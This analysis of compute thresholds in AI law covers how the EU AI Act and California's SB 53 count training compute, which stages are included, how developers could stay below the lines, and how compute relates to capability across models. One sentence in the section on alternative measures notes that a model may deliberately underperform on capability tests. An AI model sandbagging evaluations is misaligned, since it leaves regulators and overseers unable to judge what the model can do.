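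Heim and Koessler regard better training methods as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for assigning blame, but in both cases a capable model ends up below the threshold. The likelihood of circumvention may also depend on how severe the duties are. Few companies would redesign a training run to avoid filling in a form, but more might do it to avoid needing a licence, so a threshold that works for reporting could fail for licensing.

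### Compute against the alternatives

The table below gives Heim and Koessler's ratings of compute, user numbers and tested capability. It also applies their criteria to the cost and revenue tests in SB 1047 and SB 53.

| Measure | Link to risk | Easy to measure | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Hard to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes | High | High |
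| Training cost | Low to medium | Medium | Roughly | Medium | Medium |
| Developer's revenue | Low | High | Yes | High | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium | High |
| Tested capability | Medium to high | Medium | No | Medium | Low to medium |

Cost mostly measures the same thing as compute, but less exactly. The figure depends so heavily on which expenses are counted that two honest accountants could put the same model on different sides of a legal threshold. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but it contains no information about the model.

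Meyers and colleagues argue for user numbers, which are simple, hard to manipulate and unaffected by changes in training methods. The measure suits harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as biased answers or an outage at a service that many businesses depend on. It is a poor measure of the risk from weapons, where one malicious user is enough to cause harm, or from a model stolen before release. Bommasani and colleagues add that the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

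Tested capability is the measure most closely tied to harm, but test results come late, and a poor result doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The testers may have prompted the model in the wrong way, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

The two groups disagree about which of these measures outsiders can check. Heim and Koessler rate compute above capability tests because cloud companies can confirm it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeat a test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's computing resources. Both are right, but about different outsiders, since a government can demand records from a cloud company, while an academic with an ordinary account can only test the product. Some outside check is important either way. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies alone decide whether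 it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

None of the five measures is both available before training and closely tied to harm. Lawmakers can partly address this by using three of them in sequence: compute to decide who must prepare, capability tests to decide what a model needs before release, and user numbers to identify models that spread further than expected. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with each of the other two for much the same reason.

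## How exactly training compute can be counted

The case for compute thresholds relies on training compute being easy to measure. A rough figure is easy to get, but a developer near a legal threshold needs a more precise one and has to know which operations count as training. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines addresses both problems and lets developers choose between two methods.

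### Two ways to reach a figure

The first method starts from the model's architecture. The developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass, which for an ordinary language model comes to about six operations per parameter per token. The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

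Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation, and each has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second:

1. Seventy days is 6.05 million seconds, so the chips together run for 9.68 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
2. At peak speed they would perform 9.58 × 10^25 operations in that time.
3. At 40% of peak speed they perform about 3.8 × 10^25, close to Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

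Invoices and data sheets give the first three inputs, but the developer has to measure or guess utilisation. At 35%, the same run comes to 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and at 45% to 4.3 × 10^25. Utilisation stays below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data to move through memory, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series from the Commission's research centre. An outsider who knew only that range could put this run anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25.

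Using the wrong peak speed can also cause errors, because chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. A typical chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 16-bit but copied the 8-bit speed from the data sheet would roughly double its estimate.

One of the Commission's examples depends on a guess about utilisation. An image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at roughly 10^23 operations, which is also its threshold for a general-purpose model. The unrounded result is 1.08 × 10^23, but at 45% utilisation it would be 9.7 × 10^22, which is just below the threshold.

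The architecture method avoids this problem but has smaller ones. About 5% of Llama's training used very long passages, and the simple formula undercounts the compute for these. A fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is about 6% too low. The method also needs a separate calculation for each stage of training, while the hardware method captures everything the chips did, including work that shouldn't count. If two processes share the same chips, usage records can't separate them.

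### A margin of 30%

The Commission accepts any method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. If a developer reports 3.8 × 10^25, the true total could be from 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25, so the required second significant figure means little.

Even 30% may be optimistic. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two.

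They therefore propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the official figure would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. An annex to their report instead specifies the harmonic mean, which would give 9.3 × 10^24. Under the Commission's rules, the developer could report only the lower estimate, provided it honestly believed that estimate was accurate enough. Requiring both would make it harder for developers to choose the method that gives the result they prefer, but averaging doesn't help if both estimates omit the same stage of training.

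### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only compute that directly contributes to changing its parameters.

Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for the 10^25 threshold. An operation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They illustrate the second part with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

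| | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Leave out | Leave out, unless the two train together |
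| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count, with less tracking of small items |
| Combining existing models | Count the training of all the parts | Depends on the way of combining them |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count equally, but adjust for some new designs |

Both leave out experiments that produce only knowledge. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to find an efficient recipe, then use 9 × 10^24 for the final run and stay below the EU threshold. Leaving out the experiments makes sense if the aim is to predict what one model can do, since they never changed its parameters, but the official count can then be far below the compute the developer used. If a run crashes and the developer restarts from a saved copy, the general rule implies that the work up to that copy counts, because the final model builds on it, and that the lost work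 after it doesn't.

**Synthetic data** is text or other training material that a model produced. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 operations in total. Training another model of the same size on the trillion tokens it kept takes 2.4 × 10^24. If the rest of that model's training took 6 × 10^24, its total is 8.4 × 10^24 if the count excludes generating the data and 1.64 × 10^25 if the count includes it.

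The Commission would count the compute used to generate the synthetic data, including the nine-tenths that was discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. It exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute whether or not the data is public. They argue that reusable synthetic data resembles a dataset written by people, and that the same rule should apply to companies that make their data and companies that buy it. But they concede that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. The Commission's rule fits the Act better, but a developer might exploit it by publishing the data to lower its count.

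Under either approach, a developer can stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, because neither counts the compute used to train the large model.

**Combined models.** Developers can build a new model from several existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a single mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, exactly the threshold. They reason that joining models doesn't increase capability in proportion to the compute, but acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. For a model made by averaging the parameters of several others, they would add up the compute from each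 one's separate training and count any shared starting model once.

**Lower precision.** The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. They are less consistent about experimental designs that replace most multiplications with one-bit arithmetic. They suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these designs, which would reduce the count for a run of Llama's size from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. But they derived 0.16 from how much energy the operations use, which doesn't affect how many operations there are.

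Such designs also raise a legal question, because the AI Act refers to floating-point operations, while Biden's order and California's SB 53 also include integer operations. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead.

None of these totals includes inference compute, which the threshold in Biden's order also ignored, as Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out.

### Post-training in the EU and California

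Fine-tuning used to add too little compute to matter for the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that it added about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B's main run, and that post-training made up about 20% of the compute for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

They propose the same cut-off for detailed tracking, which developers could skip for operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. They chose 20% because it is slightly above the error that remains after averaging the two methods. This exemption is risky near a threshold. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of main training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training is above the EU threshold only because of the post-training, which is 18% of the total. The Commission's guidelines have no such exemption.

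The EU count can also keep rising after release. The Commission treats a developer's later updates as part of the same model, so a developer whose model starts below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total.

California's rule treats the main stages similarly. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. But the definition doesn't mention synthetic data or a margin of error. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, the EU total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The California total might be 8 × 10^25, which would leave the model outside SB 53.

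### The one-third rule

Many companies start from somebody else's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the further training uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train all of its parameters on another 5.2 trillion tokens.

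Companies often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, they use a default:

- If the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the default is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission. If it modifies an ordinary general-purpose model instead, its duties cover only the modification.

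Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* describes the April 2025 draft, which fixed the limits at a third of 10^22 and a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission made the final rule relative because training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model. A trillion extra tokens take 2.4 × 10^24 operations in a 400-billion-parameter model and 3.6 × 10^24 in a 600-billion-parameter one, so a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^24 would have caught only a company training the larger model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, also had a fixed limit at one stage, of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

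The one-third test treats extra training differently depending on which company does it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company added only 22% of the original compute, less than one-third, so it normally doesn't become a provider. If the first company had done the extra training, the model would have crossed the threshold. SB 53's definition has no one-third test, so on its face it would count both companies' compute if a model reached 10^26 this way.

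The one-third threshold is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, additional training using about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet its criterion today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### When to move the threshold

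Erben and colleagues want the compute threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not every model above a fixed level of capability. They recommend raising the EU's figure from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models are above it, what recent models can do, and how much algorithmic efficiency has improved.

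Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but limited staff and society's adaptation to the models are reasons to raise it. By one estimate, the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to stay current for six months would need to allow for roughly a doubling.

They also consider tying the threshold automatically to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Regulators would not have to decide when to update the threshold, but developers couldn't plan around it, and a leading company could influence it by choosing when to disclose a large run. The authors lean towards a permanent expert body that monitors the field continuously. If a dangerous model appeared below the threshold, they would rather have the Commission designate it individually than lower the threshold and cover many old models. That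 would suit a regulator with limited staff, provided it found such models in time.

### What outsiders could confirm

Ansari found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that the EU, US and UK all relied on companies to report their own compute and had no independent technical way to check the figures. The European Commission can ask for documents, including details of the model's design, training time and energy use. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that fails to notify it.

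The easiest check is to compare the two methods. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That would catch only very large errors. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 operations for a run that used 3 × 10^25, and the gap would be only about a factor of three.

A cloud company's bills show how many chips a developer rented and for how long, but not which work counts as training. Suppose the developer in the earlier example rented its 16,000 chips for 100 days and spent 30 of those days on failed runs and tests. At 40% utilisation, the bill would be consistent with any total up to 5.5 × 10^25 operations, though the correct count is 3.8 × 10^25. Bills are more useful for ruling out large runs. A developer that had only 2,000 such chips for 60 days couldn't have reached 10^25 even at 60% utilisation.

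This check is also limited in practice because customers can split their work between providers and some developers own their data centres. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help or the developer's consent. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

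Chip logs could be more exact. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they aren't secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a perfect meter would count operations that the Commission excludes, such as those used for safety tests or for recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Officials would still need the developer's records to know what to subtract.

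Journalists and researchers usually have less information. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, and say that large training runs usually last two to four months. With those figures and utilisation between 20% and 60%, GPT-4's compute could be from 8 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the EU threshold.

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores, using the usual relationship between compute and performance. A score higher than the reported compute would predict is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the developer underreported, because its methods may be unusually efficient.

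### How close is too close

With the Commission's 30% margin, it is uncertain whether a model is above the EU threshold if its developer reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations. A true total of 10^25 would be about 30% above the lower figure and 30% below the upper one. The two methods can differ by a factor of two, and an error that large would widen the uncertain range to between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The equivalent ranges for California are ten times higher.

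The developer must act on its estimate without waiting for a more certain figure. It must notify the Commission if the estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 and keep monitoring if it is 9.5 × 10^24. Disputes over what to count can matter far more than measurement errors. The total for the ten combined models, for example, is either 10^25 or 10^26, depending on what is counted. Llama 3.1 405B is less likely to be misclassified, because Meta's figure would have to be 3.8 times too high for the model to fall to the EU threshold, or 2.6 times too low for it to reach California's.

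## What comparisons across models show about compute and capability

Even a perfect count of operations helps regulators only if models with higher counts are usually more capable. This is hard to check across many models because benchmarks become too easy as models improve. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would score zero on the hard mathematics tests researchers use now. Recent models would get nearly everything right on the tests that suited GPT-2, so researchers can't use either kind of test to compare the two generations.

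### One scale for 179 models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 73%. The research group Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, publishes a rescaled version of the capability numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

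The researchers left compute and release dates out of the equation, so they could test afterwards whether capability is correlated with compute. They found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute is associated with about the same gain in capability.

A line fitted to models from many years overstates the effect of compute, though. A developer with ten times the compute of an earlier one usually also had better data and methods, and the line attributes the whole gain to compute. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, each of which has four models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Within a family, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average, which is a bit more than a third of the distance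 between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) on the same scale.

Capability also rose when compute stayed the same. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at fixed compute. At that pace, a little over 15 months of progress makes up for the gap in compute between the EU's threshold and California's. Compute is therefore a fair guide to which of two models from the same year is more capable but a poor one when the models are several years apart, and each law uses the same threshold in both cases.

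The within-family slope comes from only 12 models, all from one company. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses more recent data but measures prediction error, or loss, instead of compute. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and anyone can download open-weight models. Release date and loss before post-training together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch index.

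That association is strong, but release date accounts for much of it. Among models with equal loss, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of their progress came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and 19 models is a small sample for a claim about them.

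### Why the parameter count predicts less

A parameter count leaves out how much text the developer trained the model on, and the ratio of text to parameters has changed greatly. Early flagship models such as GPT-3 had one or two training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, had 250. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's annex had 60,000.

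SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, judged that Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o in capability, with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Hoffmann's scaling formula shows how a small model can beat a larger one. It predicts a loss of 1.85 for a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, while a 405-billion-parameter model trained on only two tokens per parameter would have a worse loss of 1.91. Ranking these two models by training compute gives the same order as their predicted losses, since the smaller one takes 7.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the larger one 2.0 × 10^24.

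Mixture-of-experts models such as Trinity Large added a second problem, because their total size no longer indicates how much computation each token takes. Counting only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, doesn't fully solve this. Different tokens use different parameters, so a mixture model with 13 billion active parameters can store much more knowledge than an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model.

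This case against parameter counts uses arithmetic and examples, not a measured correlation. It is still enough to rule out a figure like the "tens of billions" in Biden's order as a guide to capability, because models of that size now differ so much in training data and design.

### Sixfold a year

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI also counts gains from better data, so "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

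Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. From the Llama families, they calculated an average capability gain of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They then measured how fast the leading models had improved beyond what their extra compute would explain, which was 0.297 capability units a year. They left out models trained on the answers of other models, because the training compute of such models understates what went into them. The sixfold figure is e^(0.297/0.168).

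At a constant sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need:

- 1.7 × 10^25 after one year;
- 2.8 × 10^24 after two years;
- 4.6 × 10^23 after three years.

If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that initially required 10^26 operations would require less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. EU negotiators settled on that threshold in December 2023. After three years of such gains, a capability that initially required 10^25 operations would require 4.6 × 10^22, less than half of the Commission's 10^23 test for whether a model is general-purpose at all.

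The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, mostly because the measured benefit of extra compute differs between families. The smaller that benefit is, the more of the progress better methods must explain. Capability rises least with extra compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so that family gives the highest estimate. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it but have not found a reason to exclude it.

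Other estimates differ even more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares an earlier estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year with its own estimate of 16- to 60-fold. The earlier estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pretraining, the main training run on text, while MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

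| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Compute needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 2 slope | 4× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, average slope | 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 slope | 20× | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
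| MIRI, high end | 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. With 4.6 × 10^20 operations, a developer could train a billion-parameter model on 77 billion tokens, and nobody should expect a model that small to match one trained with 10^26. Catch-up estimates like MIRI's also depend heavily on which model they start from. If a company used a great deal of compute to train an inefficient model, later developers will match it with far less, and the calculated rate of improvement will be very high even if the best methods improved at an ordinary pace.

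The disagreement has limited importance for a legislator. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 in just over two years. The EU took about two years and eight months to go from the final trilogue to enforcing its rules on these models.

### Gains that need scale

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. The most striking evidence against it concerns the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer's advantage in experiments was about sixfold for runs of 10^15 operations and 28-fold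 at 10^17. Extrapolating to the compute that the transformer's inventors used in 2017 gives about 91-fold.

Some inventions help large developers more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to explain how this can distort the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the company can report an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. But if it used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, it might find that the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5 times.

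Davidson guesses that companies do the first calculation. The second is more relevant to a fixed legal threshold, because the worry is that somebody will reach an old level of capability with a smaller run. If most gains depend on scale, dividing by six every year overstates how quickly that happens. By the third division, the run is already down to a few times 10^24, where the newest methods may help less.

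Not all gains grow with scale, however. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on many combinations of them. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. They found the two effects mostly independent, so the combined reduction is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold per year.

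That is far slower than sixfold. The scale of the experiments may be one reason, but Patel and Han also left out post-training and the companies' private methods, and they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, since a large model has room for mediocre text. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. If they are right, the gains from data selection shrink as runs get bigger while the gains from better designs grow, so it is unclear whether the sixfold estimate should be raised or lowered for a model near a legal threshold.

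### Similar loss, 22 points apart

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A table from Epoch AI puts o3 at 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149, which still leaves a gap of about 20 points. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards good results. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a 20-point gain would have taken more than three years at their pace.

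On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51 in its strongest setting. At the average slope from the Llama families, a developer using the same recipe would need about 80 times as much training compute to gain those 0.74 units. The estimate ranges from 40 times with the steepest of the three slopes to nearly 500 with the shallowest. A slope from Meta's models may not apply to OpenAI's, but even the low figure is four times the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds.

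Both laws count the operations used in post-training, so the total would include o3's reinforcement learning. But the total barely reflects how much capability that training adds. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run, the total would double, while capability might rise by as much as it otherwise would with 80 times the compute.

Loss has the same weakness to a greater degree, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. Lorica reports a related worry from Anthropic that such a limit would lead companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

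### Compute spent on answers

Reinforcement learning may not account for all of o3's gains, because reasoning models also do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning within the same few months. It estimates that around then, in April 2024, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast. Ho and colleagues also found an acceleration that month, but their method gave a false positive in 38% of simulations without one.

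Progress did not speed up on one measure, a set of programming tasks that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the recent gain depends on how much freedom and computation a user gives the model, which nobody can tell from its training record.

Running a model many times can make it much more likely to succeed at a task without changing its training compute. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of attempts, and the user can tell when an attempt has worked. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so real attempts aren't fully independent.

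The extra attempts use very little compute compared with training. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. If each attempt runs to 50,000 tokens, 100 attempts take 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold.

Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The legal thresholds do not count that extra computation, though its cost limits its use to some extent. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run. A record benchmark score may therefore show what a model can do on a large budget, and the same model may be much weaker for an ordinary user.

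Adding inference compute to the legal total wouldn't fix the threshold. A developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use, and the total would mostly reflect how popular the model is. At 500 tokens per answer, a chatbot of the same size that gives a million harmless answers a day uses 10^20 operations daily, 100 times as many as the hacking attempts used. A limit on inference per task would be more relevant, but a developer can't enforce one on a model that anyone can download.

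### The pace in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use this loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki 2026). Two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, then analysed the data with a colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026). The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. The researchers fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

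Before the break, the loss curve was nearly flat. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's commentary on the data, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. Yet GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, already scored far above GPT-4 on every broad measure of capability. For most of that period, OpenAI's progress came from what it did after pretraining.

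In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, reports that METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own capability index. METR researchers tentatively suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays flat, and vice versa. According to the same summary, METR's updated estimate of the acceleration is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

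The break may be partly a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. This seems a reasonable default, since the data come from one company and include so few models after the break. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train on more code and the test sample is code. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, since the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference for open-weight models.

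OpenAI plots its curve against dates rather than operations, so the curve doesn't show how much of the fall came from compute. Under a scaling law, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the curve flatten. For it to steepen, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, improved its methods, or both. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that better methods accounted for much of the progress, at least at Anthropic.

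### From capability to harm

All of these studies measure how well models do on tests or predict text, and none measures harm. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are often unrealistic.

A general score also hides differences in the particular skills a regulator may care about. Ho and colleagues' equation explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the rest reflects real differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Two models with the same overall capability can therefore differ in how well they write code, and presumably in how well they exploit flaws in it.

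Lorica notes that advances in cybersecurity have accompanied falling loss. Cybersecurity is the closest thing to a dangerous ability in these comparisons, but many other things improved over the same years, so this is weak evidence that lower loss led to the advances.

Measuring the link between compute and harm directly would require data on serious incidents attributed to particular models, adjusted for each model's number of users and its safeguards. The adjustment would be difficult. The models with the most compute tend to have the most users, so they would probably generate more incident reports even if each conversation were equally safe. Stronger safeguards, however, would reduce the count. Serious incidents are also rare, so a single one could change the result.

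According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. The capability data support the first claim, since the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. The evidence for the second claim, and for the opposite view that risk rises steadily with compute, is so far mainly arguments and individual cases.

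## Models and incidents the thresholds missed

One highly capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations disproves the claim that all such models need at least that many, but it doesn't show how often a threshold fails. Measuring that would require counting the dangerous and harmless models on both sides of the threshold. Such cases also get attention because they are surprising, so a list of them will make failures look more common than they are.

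### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated these figures. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then clarified that the figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

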